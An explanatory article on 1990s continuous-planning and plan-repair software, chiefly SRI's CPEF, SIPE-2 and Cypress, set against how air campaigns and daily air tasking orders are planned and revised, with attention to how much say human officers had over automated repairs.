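# Continuous planning and human-directed plan repair in CPEF and related 1990s systems

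## How air campaigns were planned, and the 1990s programmes to automate the work

Continuous planning is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a program keeps revising a plan while people or machines carry it out. Most earlier planning programs stopped once they had produced a plan that would work if the world behaved as expected. A continuous planner also monitors events and changes the plan when they contradict the assumptions it relies on. Plan repair means changing part of an existing plan so that it works again, rather than planning afresh. The repair is human-directed when a person can steer it, for instance by choosing among possible repairs or telling the program what kind to look for.

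Several American and British groups built such programs in the 1990s, largely for military sponsors. The best documented for air campaigns is the Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF). SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, built it in 1997 and 1998 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and ran it only against a simple simulator. CPEF followed an earlier SRI system, Cypress. Related systems elsewhere included O-Plan at the University of Edinburgh and the Barrel Allocator, an airlift scheduler from Carnegie Mellon University. People had a say in all of these systems. To judge how much of a say they had, what information they had, and whether their involvement improved the plans, one needs some idea of how an air force plans a campaign.

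### The air commander and the daily order

In an American joint operation, which involves more than one of the armed services, one officer, the Joint Force Air Component Commander (JFACC), normally runs the air campaign. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Warfare* (2000), a doctrine manual from just after CPEF's time, the post normally goes to the commander who brings the largest share of the aircraft and has the means to control them. The JFACC works for the Joint Force Commander, who directs land, sea and air forces together. The Navy keeps the aircraft it needs to defend the fleet. The Marine Corps keeps control of its own aircraft but offers the JFACC a number of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The JFACC recommends the apportionment, the share of the total air effort that goes to each kind of operation, but the Joint Force Commander decides it.

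The planning staff derives air objectives from the Joint Force Commander's objectives and looks for the enemy's centres of gravity, the sources of its strength or its will to fight. From these it draws up a prioritised list of targets, then a master air attack plan that matches aircraft and weapons to targets, and finally the air tasking order (ATO), which assigns aircraft to missions for one day. Under the doctrine, a target belongs on the list only if the planners can show how destroying it serves an objective. The manual adds that destroying a target does not by itself mean that the objective has been met. Its example is air superiority, the freedom to use the air while denying it to the enemy. The number of one's own sorties is a poor measure of success there, and the number of enemy sorties is a better one. Adding evidence on enemy morale and readiness improves the measure further but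 makes it harder to quantify and more subjective.

The ATO is long and dense. It lists call signs, aircraft types, targets, times over target, radio frequencies, and which tanker refuels which aircraft and when. It usually leaves tactics to the units and flight leaders, an arrangement airmen call decentralised execution.

Producing one takes about three days. Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out the current schedule in a study of military decision software. As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe it, the notional cycle runs as follows:

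| Stage | Hours before the flying day starts | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list |
| Choice of weapons, allocation of aircraft | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan |
| Writing and sending out the order | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Missions flown |

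Since a new cycle starts every day, the staff is preparing three more orders while pilots fly today's. The doctrine of 2000 has the same steps in the same sequence, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the 72-hour timeline "decades-old". The timeline still confuses senior officers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Component Commander Handbook* (2023) warns new air commanders that the apportionment a Joint Force Commander approves applies to flying about 72 hours away, and that people commonly mistake it for a decision about the present day.

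### Why orders changed

The best record of what happens to a daily order under pressure comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which Lieutenant General Charles Horner was JFACC. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), written by civilian and military analysts under the historian Eliot Cohen, describes a control centre that grew from about 300 people in peacetime to nearly 2,000, many of whom did not know one another. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, Horner's chief planner, recalled that the system should have supported 1,500 to 2,000 sorties a day, or 2,400 at most. Around the tenth day he was asking for an order with more than 3,000.

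Horner had the centre prepare orders for only the first two days of the war, because he wanted his planners to learn "how to do chaos war". He also pressed the staff to get each order out on time and to keep late changes down, and these aims conflicted. The control centre's log for 13 February 1991 notes that the order went out on time, though it "required 231 changes". It is unclear from the log entry whether the staff made the changes before or after they issued the order, and the figure covers a single day, so it cannot be taken as a rate for the whole war.

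Plans changed for several reasons. Bad weather hid targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, commanders diverted F-15Es, among the most valuable bombers available, from planned strikes to hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Priorities also shifted. By the survey's account, Horner told his staff on 20 January that Scuds were a high priority, but by 24 January they no longer were. The emphasis had risen and fallen in about the time it takes to prepare one order. The Army and Marines also set a fire support coordination line, beyond which aircraft could strike without coordinating with the troops nearby. On 17 February the Army's liaison team told the control centre that one corps had moved its line three minutes earlier. Any mission planned around the old line could now endanger friendly troops.

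People also disagreed about who could make a change. Colonel Al Doman, who directed combat operations, worked through the control system and liaison officers from other forces to adjust the order in near-real time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support*. Glosson could and did bypass the order by giving instructions directly to his wing commanders. Lieutenant General Calvin Waller, the deputy commander of the whole theatre, lost patience with the constant switching and told Glosson not to change another target without his approval. Glosson replied that a planner either compensates for lost missions or cancels everything and waits for another day. Both had a point, and they were arguing about authority rather than the merits of any particular target.

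Late changes are also hard because missions depend on one another. A strike aircraft in an ATO needs a tanker, a slot in crowded airspace and often jamming or escort aircraft, and other missions depend on the same tanker and slot. Moving it to a new target therefore forces changes elsewhere in the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco judge that staff lack the time to work these out in all but the simplest cases. The target list locks 36 hours before execution, after which staff can add a handful of urgent targets but not dozens. One of the pair watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike a couple of dozen known targets that had newly become important. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software should work out the consequences of a change and offer an officer options. In July 2026 they found no Air Force tool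 in open reporting that managed the whole cycle this way.

### Planning by refinement

SRI approached the problem with hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. An HTN planner replaces a broad task with smaller tasks, then replaces those in turn, until only actions that someone can carry out remain. It draws the replacements from a library of operators, each of which describes one way to carry out one kind of task. An operator's essential parts are the task it accomplishes, the conditions under which it applies, and the smaller tasks that replace that task, with any ordering among them.

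The planner works in a loop. It picks a task that is still too broad to execute, finds the operators that fit the task and whose conditions hold, chooses one, and adds the operator's smaller tasks to the plan. It then checks whether the new tasks interfere with the rest of the plan, for example by claiming the same resource. If no operator fits, or if it cannot resolve a conflict, the planner goes back to an earlier choice and tries a different operator.

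In the planning knowledge that SRI encoded for CPEF, for example, the strategy for winning air superiority over enemy territory is "Breach and Extend" (Myers 2000). Karen Myers led the project, and *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* was its final report to the sponsors.

1. The objective is air superiority over the sectors that the campaign will attack. The Breach and Extend operator replaces it with two tasks: break through the enemy's air defences at the border, then widen the opening to the other sectors.
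2. For the breach the library has three alternatives: one sector wide, two sectors wide, or every sector along the hostile border. Suppose the planner takes the narrowest and picks sector A.
3. Air superiority in sector A means bringing two threats down to an acceptable level, surface-to-air missiles and interceptor aircraft. Each becomes a task.
4. The library models each threat as a network of parts that work together, such as launchers and radars. One operator blinds the defences by attacking the early-warning and ground-control radars.
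5. If sector A has two such radars, the planner adds a mission against each, and these missions are entries for the ATO.

The chosen sector and the number of radars in steps 2 and 5 are invented, but the strategies and alternatives come from Myers's account. Defensive planning works the same way. For each place the enemy threatens, the planner chooses among fighter patrols overhead, patrols at the border, patrols over the bases the threat comes from, and an attack on the threat before it can move.

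HTN planning suited air campaigns because it produces a plan that links each objective to the missions that serve it, as doctrine requires. The plan shows how the staff intends to achieve each objective and gives the reason for every mission. For example, a radar is attacked to blind the defences, which helps open sector A, which in turn helps win air superiority. An officer can also change the plan at the relevant level, for instance by asking for a wider breach, without editing the details of individual missions.

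Myers reported that CPEF generated a plan in less than a minute, and that a finished plan contained several thousand nodes (the tasks and other elements in the network) and could be refined through as many as 25 levels. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco infer from an Air Force dissertation that a human staff spends 12 to 18 hours on the allocation and scheduling step alone. The two times are for different work, and SRI's knowledge base had only coarse geography, covered only selected air objectives, and could propose only strategies that someone had already written into it. Still, CPEF's speed makes human review difficult, and a faster computer would not help, because nobody can read several thousand nodes in a minute. A reviewer has to look at a summary of the plan, or at a few high-level choices, and trust the rest.

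### Two research programmes

Much of the money for this work came through two American programmes. One was the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, which began around 1990. ARPA was DARPA's name for part of that decade, and Rome Laboratory was an Air Force research centre in Rome, New York. They paid universities and companies to develop planning and scheduling software, much of it for moving forces overseas. They organised the work around integrated feasibility demonstrations, in which contractors had to make their separate programs work together on a military problem. SRI and the Edinburgh group took part.

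The DARPA programme that followed was named after the JFACC and was meant to cover the air commander's whole job. DARPA funded SRI's work, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's site in Rome monitored the contract, which began in April 1997 and was due to run for three years, but the initial programme ended in December 1998. Logicon, a defence contractor, built PlanGen, the programme's main system for generating plans. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute supplied an interface technology that SRI adapted for entering advice to the planner. Its researchers also worked with SRI and Carnegie Mellon on CommonP, a shared language in which the different planners and schedulers could represent a plan. Myers described CPEF as almost a miniature of the system the programme envisioned, covering a narrow part of the problem from beginning to end.

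Demonstrations set the pace of CPEF's development too. SRI showed a first version in December 1997, about eight months into the contract, and Myers conceded that its abilities were "somewhat shallow and brittle" for lack of time. For the next demonstration, in June 1998, SRI moved CPEF to a framework that could run on several machines at once, connected it to PlanGen so that it could create and repair options on request, and rewrote its planning knowledge for Cyberland, the programme's common scenario. In November 1998 the team demonstrated advice-directed planning and repair during execution to a visiting officer, Colonel McCorry. Such a schedule favours work on connecting programs. A successful demonstration shows that the parts work together on a scenario their builders prepared, but not how often a repair would have been the right one, or whether an officer would plan better with the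 software than without it.

Myers argued that air campaigns require so much knowledge and experience that automated tools would never completely replace high-level human decisions, so CPEF could run by itself but let users direct it when they wished. The Gulf War shows how many questions this leaves open. A system that revises plans needs a rule for when to revise, such as after a change in the weather, the discovery of a new missile site, a certain number of failed missions, or a commander's feeling that the campaign has stalled. Someone or something then has to decide on the revision, and in 1991 even the generals did not agree on who that was. The person who decides may see only the proposed change, or several alternatives, or the consequences for every other mission that shares a tanker. Meanwhile, aircraft are already in the air under the old order, and the system must hold them back,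 let them go on, or change the plan without waiting for an answer.

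## Repairing one part of a plan while the rest runs in SIPE-2 and Cypress

CPEF's method of repairing plans came from SIPE (System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring), an older SRI program that David Wilkins developed in the early 1980s with Air Force money. Its successor, SIPE-2, did the planning in both Cypress and CPEF. Wilkins added repair to SIPE in 1984. He had in mind a mobile robot that might drop a screw or miss an object it was trying to grasp, but he kept the method general. In *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE*, Wilkins (1985) described a program that is given a plan, a description of the world and a report of something unexpected. It must change the plan so that it still reaches the original goal, while keeping as much of the old plan as is reasonable.

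Earlier programs kept either too much or too little of a plan when something went wrong. SRI's robot Shakey used an executor called PLANEX, which Fritz's survey *Execution Monitoring* (2005) dates to 1972. Before each step, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still reach the goal, and resumed there. It could skip a step that luck had made unnecessary or repeat one that had failed, but it could not add a step. If the robot's model wrongly credited an action with some effect, PLANEX could repeat the action forever. By contrast, when a decision no longer held, a 1975 system by Philip Hayes deleted everything that depended on any effect of that decision, then planned again for the higher-level goals. Wilkins thought this wasteful, because an action can fail in one of its effects and succeed in the others, and the parts of the plan that depend on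 the successful effects are still sound.

### How SIPE found what had gone wrong

SIPE could keep more of the plan because it recorded why each part was there. When one step achieved a condition that a later step needed, the plan linked the two steps, so SIPE could determine how long the condition had to hold. It also listed the conditions that were already true and that later steps relied on, so that it could check them during execution, and it stored the preconditions that justified each operator it chose. Planning researchers call such a record a dependency structure.

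SIPE treated goals and preconditions differently. The planner tried to make goals true, but it never tried to make a precondition true, because a false precondition meant that the operator was the wrong choice. In Wilkins's example, John has to get to the airport, and the operator for taking a taxi has the precondition that he has no working car. If his car turns out to work, he no longer has a reason to take a taxi, and the program should look for another way to the airport. If SIPE had treated the precondition as a goal, it would have tried to disable the car so that the taxi plan still applied.

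During execution a person typed in whatever had changed. Wilkins expected that a program interpreting the robot's sensors would eventually do this. SIPE then added an imaginary action to the plan, which he named "Mother Nature", and attributed the change to it. It worked out what else must have changed as a result, recalculated the effects of the later steps, and searched the rest of the plan for six kinds of problem. Each had a fixed response:

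| Problem in the plan | SIPE's response |
|---|---|
| The action just finished did not achieve its purpose | Add the purpose to the plan as a new goal |
| A condition that later steps rely on has stopped being true | Substitute another object; if none will do, make the condition a goal |
| A later step uses an object whose location, say, is now unknown | Add a test, so that the step runs only once the location is known |
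| A condition that should already be true at some later step will be false | Make the condition a goal |
| A precondition behind a later part of the plan has become false | Substitute another object; if none will do, remove that part and plan it again |
| Parallel branches have finished, but their results do not all hold | Add the missing results as parallel goals |

Only one of the six responses removes part of the plan. The others change an object or add something, and SIPE's ordinary planner then finds steps for any new goals and checks that those steps do not conflict with the rest of the plan.

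*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) prints in full a run that shows the method on toy blocks. The program had to put block A on block C and, in parallel, any blue block on any red one, for which it planned to use the red block R2. After the first move, the user typed that another block, D, was now on top of R2. The program reported that R2 was no longer clear, found that the red block R1 was, and finished with the same two moves, using R1 instead. Wilkins then ran the problem again with a rule against using R1. No substitute existed, so the program made "R2 is clear" a goal, and the planner added a move that put D back on the table first.

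The user had two tasks in these runs, choosing which ready step came next and entering any unexpected effects. The program printed the problem it had found, the repair it was attempting and the new plan. It did not wait for anyone to accept the repair, and the user could not request a different one.

SIPE also relied heavily on what that person typed. Wilkins assumed that each report was correct and that nothing else had gone wrong except what the program could deduce from it. He conceded that this left out some of the hardest problems, such as turning a camera image into facts or coping with an unreliable sensor. Air campaigns have the same difficulty, since early reports of strike damage may well be wrong.

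Wilkins wrote that the program made "reasonable guesses" about repairs and that one should not expect very impressive performance without knowledge of the particular domain. It rejected any substitution that caused a new problem elsewhere, however small, because it had no way to compare one set of problems with another. It did not detect when the same error kept recurring, and it kept proposing the same fix. By his account, the method handled many kinds of small error but could not solve difficult problems when the world had changed drastically. He reported that it had "proved useful in two test domains" but gave no figures.

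He had also designed, but not yet built, a language in which people could write recovery instructions in advance. For a dropped screw, the instruction would be to fetch another from the hopper rather than search the floor. Some instructions could bypass the search for problems, and SIPE would then assume that they had worked. People could have used their judgement in repair this way, but only before knowing exactly what would go wrong.

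### Removing a wedge

SIPE removes a part of the plan that Wilkins called a wedge, a term from Earl Sacerdoti's earlier planner NOAH. A wedge consists of all the lower-level tasks that the planner derived from one task. The program finds them by starting at that task and following the links down to the most detailed level. The removed part looks like a wedge if the plan is drawn as a tree with the main objective at the top.

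Here is an invented plan with 12 missions, which uses the air-superiority strategy from the previous section:

- Breach the border defences through sector A
  - Reduce the missile threat: blind the launchers by attacking the two warning radars (2 missions)
  - Reduce the interceptor threat: attack one airfield (3 missions)
- Extend air superiority to sector C (7 missions)

Three events could upset it.

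1. Fog closes the base of a squadron that is due to attack a radar. Another squadron with suitable aircraft is free, so the program substitutes it. All 12 missions stay in the plan.
2. Intelligence officers report that the launchers have radars of their own. The blinding operator has the precondition that the launchers depend on the two warning radars, and this is now false. No substitute will help. The program removes the wedge under "reduce the missile threat", which contains the two radar missions, and puts the bare task back into the plan. The planner then chooses another operator, a direct attack on the launchers, and adds four missions. The other ten missions are unaffected.
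3. The same report arrives, but nobody knows where the launchers are, so the operator for a direct attack does not apply either. The program moves up to the parent task, the breach, and removes everything under it. That includes the three airfield missions, although nothing was wrong with them. It then plans the breach again through sector B. The seven missions in sector C survive if they still fit with the new breach.

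In 1985 SIPE could do what the first two cases need but not the third. Wilkins wrote that the program might replan from higher-level goals when a local repair failed, but he had not implemented this. By the time of CPEF, it was part of the method. As Myers described it in 2000, the program identifies the tasks at the root of the failure, removes the wedge under each, and generates a new subplan for it. If it cannot, it tries the same with the parent task, and continues upward until it succeeds.

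When a planner removes tasks, it must also remove the restrictions that its choices imposed elsewhere in the plan. In the invented plan, the decision to blind the launchers may have restricted a mission to squadrons that carry anti-radar missiles. Once that decision is removed, the restriction makes no sense and could rule out a good repair. SIPE stored each restriction with the choice that had imposed it, so dropping the choice also removed the restriction.

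An unexpected favorable change could also lead SIPE to remove a wedge. If the enemy moved its interceptors out of range of sector A, the three airfield missions would be unnecessary. SIPE would drop them if everything the wedge was meant to achieve at the higher levels was already true and dropping them caused no problem later. It considered only one candidate wedge, and if that wedge did not meet both conditions, SIPE left the plan unchanged.

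### Cypress and the switch to asynchronous repair

In the blocks-world runs, execution stopped while SIPE repaired the plan. This synchronous repair is acceptable when only a robot arm has to wait, but an air force cannot halt every aircraft while a planner works on one failed mission. Asynchronous repair changes the affected part of the plan while the rest continues to run.

SRI built Cypress between 1990 and 1993, under the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, to repair one part of a plan while the rest runs. It combined two existing programs, SIPE-2 for planning and a version of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) called PRS-CL for execution. PRS has a library of procedures, each tied to a goal or an event, and it runs continuously, starting whichever procedure fits what has just happened. A team under Michael Georgeff had already used it to monitor the Space Shuttle's Reaction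 Control System, which feeds the small jets that steer the craft. Wilkins and Myers report in *Integrating Planning and Reactive Control* that PRS could detect and recover from most of that system's possible malfunctions, including leaks, sensor faults and failed jets.

SIPE-2 and PRS represented actions differently, so neither could read what the other produced. The project's final report, *Planning in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Wilkins, Myers and colleagues, 1994), describes the solution, a common language called Act. Each entry in the language, also called an Act, can serve as an operator for the planner or as a fragment of a plan for the executor. Translators converted Acts into the form each program used, and converted SIPE-2's finished plans into Acts that PRS could carry out. The team also had to extend PRS, because SIPE-2's plans contained constructs that none of PRS's earlier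 procedures had used.

The planner worked only to a certain level of detail, and the executor filled in the rest from the library as it went along. When something unexpected happened, Cypress went through these steps, in Wilkins and Myers's account:

1. PRS looked for a stored Act that dealt with the event, such as a standard operating procedure. Many events went no further than this.
2. If the event had caused a failure that no stored Act could repair, PRS called the planner. In the military example a country withdraws permission to fly through its airspace, and the plan depends on that route.
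3. A second PRS agent, a separate copy of the executor, sent the request to SIPE-2. Meanwhile the first agent went on executing the threads of the plan that the failure had not touched.
4. SIPE-2 removed the actions that used the closed airspace and replaced them with another way of moving the forces. It chose actions that would not interfere with those still running.
5. The first agent received the new plan, merged it with what it was already doing, and continued.

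PRS could merge the new thread in the last step without stopping the others because SIPE-2's repair had left the running actions alone. If SIPE-2 had planned everything from scratch, PRS might have received a plan that didn't include the actions it had already started, and it would have had to abandon them. This would be a reason to keep the old plan even if planning from scratch took no time or computation. However, the planner still has to assume that the running actions will turn out as expected. If one fails while the planner is working, the repaired plan may already be out of date when it arrives.

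The system replanned only when its library had no procedure for an event, no matter how serious the event was. The people who wrote the procedures therefore set the threshold for replanning, though they probably didn't think of it that way.

Wilkins and Myers tested all of Cypress on one application, a military operations plan for deterring several threats. They extended a problem from the Planning Initiative's second integrated demonstration, in January 1992. The knowledge base held about 100 operators, 500 objects with 15 to 20 properties each, and 2,200 facts about the starting situation. The plans had from several dozen to 200 actions, many of them parallel. Another SRI program, Gister-CL, helped choose forces for particular missions by weighing uncertain information.

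Wilkins and Myers believed they were the first to change a complex parallel plan while it ran and adapt the execution to match. Earlier systems had either stopped to replan or made local changes to rules without looking ahead. The airspace example supports the claim that this could be done, but not how well, because the paper doesn't report how long the repair took, how many repairs were attempted or how the method compared with any other. *Planning and Reacting in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments* (Wilkins, Myers and colleagues, 1995) also lists real-time tracking and fault diagnosis among Cypress's "demanding applications", but the Shuttle fault diagnosis used only PRS, so it is not evidence about repair.

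### What people did in Cypress

The final report lists interaction with a human planner among the requirements for an automated planning system. Cypress met this requirement mostly through graphical tools that let people view plans as diagrams and draw and edit Acts on screen. People also set the goals and wrote the library. During execution, according to the final report, replanning occurs "whenever PRS-CL decides it is necessary". In Wilkins and Myers's account, the executor requests a new plan and the planner returns it without a person in between. They do not describe anyone reviewing the new plan before the forces carry it out.

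Wilkins and Myers wrote that in space Cypress would be most useful where people were not directly involved, such as on a planetary rover. The rover would drive around an obstacle using stored procedures and call the planner only when it could make no further progress in its intended direction. Mission controllers on Earth cannot approve each detour without long delays. Wilkins and Myers also suggested an assistant for astronauts that would handle routine malfunctions and alert the crew to events affecting the whole mission. That is closer to what an air commander needs, but it was a proposal.

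The military example differs because each possible repair has consequences that a library of 100 operators is unlikely to capture in full. When a country closes its airspace, the alternatives may include asking another government for permission, using a longer route that needs more tankers, or arriving later. SIPE-2 could find a route that satisfied every condition in its model, but it could not account for a diplomatic objection that nobody had entered. *Asynchronous Dynamic Replanning in a Multiagent Planning Architecture* (Wilkins and Myers, 1996) describes plans to move the Cypress technology into a system for large problems that need both human and computer experts. SRI later gave users more say over repairs in CPEF.

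### Whether the old plan is worth keeping

The two arguments for repairing a plan instead of making a new one are that repair is quicker and that it disrupts less. Fritz calls the claim about speed an intuition, and Wilkins's papers and the paper by Wilkins and Myers contain no measurements that test it.

Trying local repair first saves time on average only if it succeeds often enough. Suppose a local attempt takes time *r* whether or not it works, planning the whole thing afresh takes time *c*, and local repair succeeds with probability *p*. A planner that tries repair first and starts again only if that fails will take *r* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is less than *c* only if *p* is greater than *r*/*c*. If a local attempt takes 10 seconds and a new plan takes 50, repair has to succeed more than one time in five to save time. The method that climbs from task to parent can lose more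 time, since it may fail at several levels before it succeeds. In the worst case it reaches the top and has to plan everything anyway, which takes longer than starting afresh.

SIPE kept *r* small by limiting the search in each repair attempt. It substituted one object at a time and considered only one wedge when a lucky event had made some steps unnecessary. These limits also made failure more likely, and Wilkins did not report how often the attempts succeeded. Keeping the old plan can also prevent a solution, because planning from scratch may solve a problem by moving a tanker that the repair has to leave where it is.

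Speed is a weak argument for plan repair in air campaigns. CPEF could generate a whole plan in under a minute, and a staff working on a three-day cycle would hardly notice the seconds that repair might save. Myers also noted that repair based on dependency structures can take a lot of computing. It yields a provably correct plan, in the sense that a simulated run reaches the original goals, but the proof covers only the model, which may be wrong. Myers suggested that a continuous planner should also have quick rules of thumb that give up this guarantee for speed, much as Wilkins had proposed for the dropped screw.

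A planner could avoid repair altogether by working out in advance what to do in every situation. Fritz discusses one such proposal, Marcel Schoppers's "universal plans" from 1987. The program reasons backwards from the goal and stores the right action for every situation from which the goal is reachable. A large problem has too many situations for this to work. If only 100 of the 2,200 starting facts in the Cypress example could change, each either true or false, there would be about 10^30 combinations to cover.

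The better argument for repairing only part of a plan is that it causes less disruption. Myers wanted repairs to be conservative, changing as little of the plan as possible, because people need continuity and redirecting forces can be disruptive. Redirecting one air mission, for example, can affect others that share its tankers and airspace.

Fritz accepts that changing a plan has drawbacks but objects to measuring them by the size of the change, citing a 1998 paper by Myers on CPEF as an example. He argues that the planner should include these drawbacks in its model, look for the best plan with them taken into account, and keep checking whether the current plan is still the best available. SIPE checked only whether the plan still worked. Apart from taking an occasional lucky shortcut, it would continue with a plan that events had made needlessly dangerous or slow, as long as no condition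 had failed.

He is right that the number of changes is a poor measure. In the invented plan, replacing the two radar missions is a small repair, but it may be the most disruptive one possible if those aircraft are already in the air. Replacing ten missions due to fly in two days might not affect the crews and might take the planning staff an afternoon. A rule that minimises changes would select the first repair. His remedy is hard to apply, though, because someone has to put a number on how bad it is to recall a crew in flight, or for a commander to lose confidence in a plan that keeps changing. Conservative repair needs no such numbers, which is probably much of its appeal. An officer who knows which crews have taken off could often choose between the two repairs without numbers too, but Cypress, as Wilkins and Myers describe it, sent the planner's single repair straight to the executor.

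## How CPEF watched a plan and judged which failures mattered

In Cypress, the executor requested a new plan whenever its library had no procedure for an event. CPEF moved the decision to replan into a separate component, the Plan Manager, which ran continuously and controlled the rest of the system. SRI built it by adapting PRS, the executor from Cypress, to this new role. Myers described the Plan Manager as a kind of workflow manager, a program that keeps a process moving by assigning its tasks. In CPEF, that process was making a plan, tracking it and keeping it workable.

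The Plan Manager watched for events that affected the plan, followed the plan's progress and oversaw any changes to it, all in parallel. It could also run a smaller plan beside the main one, such as the rescue of a pilot who had come down in enemy territory. It directed four other programs:

- The Planner generated and changed plans. It combined SIPE-2 with the Advisable Planner, an SRI module through which a user could say what kind of plan to produce.
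- The Plan Repair module took repair requests from the Plan Manager and ran the Planner to meet them.
- The Plan Server stored plans and alternatives to them.
- The simulator, SIMFLEX, took the place of the real campaign. It ran through the plan and returned a report on each action.

A person did the remaining job, situation assessment. SIMFLEX reported only on single actions, such as whether a mission had succeeded, so someone had to work out from these reports how the campaign was going, for example whether the enemy could still defend a sector. Air Force doctrine makes this distinction between destroying a target and meeting an objective. The person could send an assessment to CPEF at any time. SRI expected other projects in the JFACC programme to supply automatic assessments eventually and designed CPEF to accept them.

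### Tracking work that other people do

A program that controls a robot carries out its own plan, but in an air campaign, pilots, intelligence staff and other personnel carry out the plan, and the software can only follow their progress. Myers called this indirect execution.

With indirect execution, the Plan Manager might have no information about whether a mission had taken place, whereas a robot's controller at least has a record of the commands it has sent. Reports could arrive long after a mission, or never, or leave its result unclear, as when smoke hides a target from the aircraft that comes to photograph it. The Plan Manager therefore accepted three outcomes for any action: success, failure and unknown. Changing the plan also took more time and resources than redirecting a robot, because people had to stop one activity and start another. An aircrew that turns back for no good reason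 loses a sortie and wastes the support that went with it, whereas a robot loses only a few seconds.

Reports also had to reach CPEF in a form it could use. In the demonstrations a user typed them in. Myers's notes for demonstrators warn that a typing mistake produced no error message. The expected response did not happen, and the notes advise typing the report again. PlanGen passed each event as a fixed string of text, so SRI had to write tables that matched every complete string to something CPEF could interpret. CPEF could not interpret a change that nobody had listed in advance. SRI built this prototype in a hurry, but any system that depends on people for its information has a similar difficulty, because a lack of bad news can mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that the news was lost.

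To follow the plan, the Plan Manager used what Myers called a flow model. If one action came before another in the plan, it waited for a report on the earlier action and responded to it before considering the later one. This kept the tracking simple and suited SIMFLEX, which waited for the Plan Manager to confirm each of its reports before continuing, so the simulated war could never get far ahead of the Plan Manager.

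In a real war, reports would arrive out of order. For example, a plan might include an attack on a radar at 02:00, followed by a strike through the same sector at 04:00. At 05:00 the strike leader reports that missiles shot down two aircraft, but there is no report on the radar yet because intelligence staff are still waiting for photographs. Under the flow model, the Plan Manager cannot process the strike report until it has an outcome for the radar attack, even though the losses are the best evidence so far that the radar attack failed. Reporting that outcome as "unknown" would let it continue, but someone has to send that report. Myers wrote that a more general tracker would respond to outcomes in any order, but SRI did not build one.

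The order of steps in a plan could delay CPEF's response even to a failure that a user reported directly. In SRI's 1998 demonstration, a user told CPEF that the breach of the enemy's defences had failed, but the repair started only when tracking reached the step at which the plan checked the breach. Myers warned in the instructions that this could take several minutes. The Plan Manager also dealt with only one failure at a time, so a failure that occurred during a repair had to wait until the repair was complete. The Planner could therefore take minutes to work out a repair that the newer failure had already made useless. Myers wanted CPEF to be able to interrupt a repair and include the new failure in it, but the programme ended before SRI could add this.

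### Monitors and the assumptions behind a plan

A continuous planner needs to know about outside events as well as the plan's own actions. For example, the enemy may move a missile battery that no mission was due to attack until Thursday. CPEF watched for such events with monitors, which are rules that pair an event with a response. SRI sorted monitors into three classes.

| Class | What it watches for | Example from Myers |
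|---|---|---|
| Failure monitor | A failure during execution | Certain critical targets survive, so the plan for the breach has to change |
| Knowledge monitor | The arrival of information that a decision needs | A weather update comes in, so the choice of aircraft and munitions can go ahead |
| Assumption monitor | A change that contradicts a condition the plan relies on | A new threat appears that the defensive plan did not allow for |

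SRI never finished the part of the work that included knowledge monitors. Its programmers changed SIPE-2 so that it could postpone a decision while information was missing, but they did not connect this to CPEF's monitors, which would have prompted the planner to return to the decision. Such a monitor would also need a time limit, or the planner might wait indefinitely for a report that never came. SRI had also begun to let the planner fill gaps with default assumptions and intended monitors to check these later, but that connection was missing too. CPEF's assumption monitors therefore covered facts in the planner's database but not its default assumptions, which were presumably more likely to be wrong.

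An assumption monitor warns the staff before anything has failed. If intelligence officers learn on Monday that the enemy has moved a target due for attack on Wednesday, the staff can still change Wednesday's order. Without the monitor, the software would detect the problem only when the aircraft returned without having attacked the target.

Users could write monitors of any class themselves. CPEF also generated assumption monitors automatically, once it had a plan, in these steps:

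1. Go through the record of how the planner refined the objective into missions. At each point, collect the conditions under which the chosen operator applies.
2. Keep only the conditions that can change. Troops move, but mountains do not.
3. Drop any condition that an earlier step of the plan brings about.
4. Drop any condition that the domain model, SRI's description of air campaigns, marks as not worth watching.
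5. Give each remaining condition the response that the domain model lays down for it.

According to Myers, the third step removes a large number of conditions. Many of the conditions that later missions need are false when the war begins, and the earlier missions are meant to make them true. A monitor on one of these conditions would fire immediately and report a problem that the plan was about to solve.

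In an invented plan, aircraft attack two warning radars in sector A on the first night to blind the missile launchers there. On the third night, a strike force crosses a neutral country and sector A to bomb an airfield. The plan's operators have six conditions in total.

| Condition | What the algorithm does with it |
|---|---|
| Sector A lies on the enemy's border | Drops it, because borders stay where they are |
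| The launchers depend on the two warning radars | Creates a monitor; response: repair the plan |
| The launchers are blind when the strike force passes | Drops it, because the radar attacks bring it about |
| The sky over the airfield is clear | Drops it, because the strike is still two days away |
| The neutral country allows overflight | Creates a monitor; response: alert the user |
| The codes that identify friendly aircraft are secure | Creates a monitor; response: run the standard procedure for issuing new codes |

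If both radar attacks succeed but intelligence officers report on the second day that the launchers have their own radars, no mission has failed. The monitor on the launchers still fires, and the Plan Manager requests a repair a day before the strike force is due to fly past them. A domain model can also take time into account. Myers's example was the weather condition. Because weather fluctuates, CPEF could disregard it until a critical period just before the missions that depended on it.

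The algorithm has gaps. Once the radar attacks have blinded the launchers, no assumption monitor checks that they stay blind. If the enemy brings in a replacement radar on the second night, a person or a check written into the plan has to catch it. The algorithm also collects only conditions that someone has written into an operator. SRI had left detailed resource requirements out of the air-campaign knowledge base because the knowledge base came from a larger system in which a separate scheduler handled them. A tanker shortage, which would be a serious worry for a real staff, would therefore probably not have set off any of the generated monitors.

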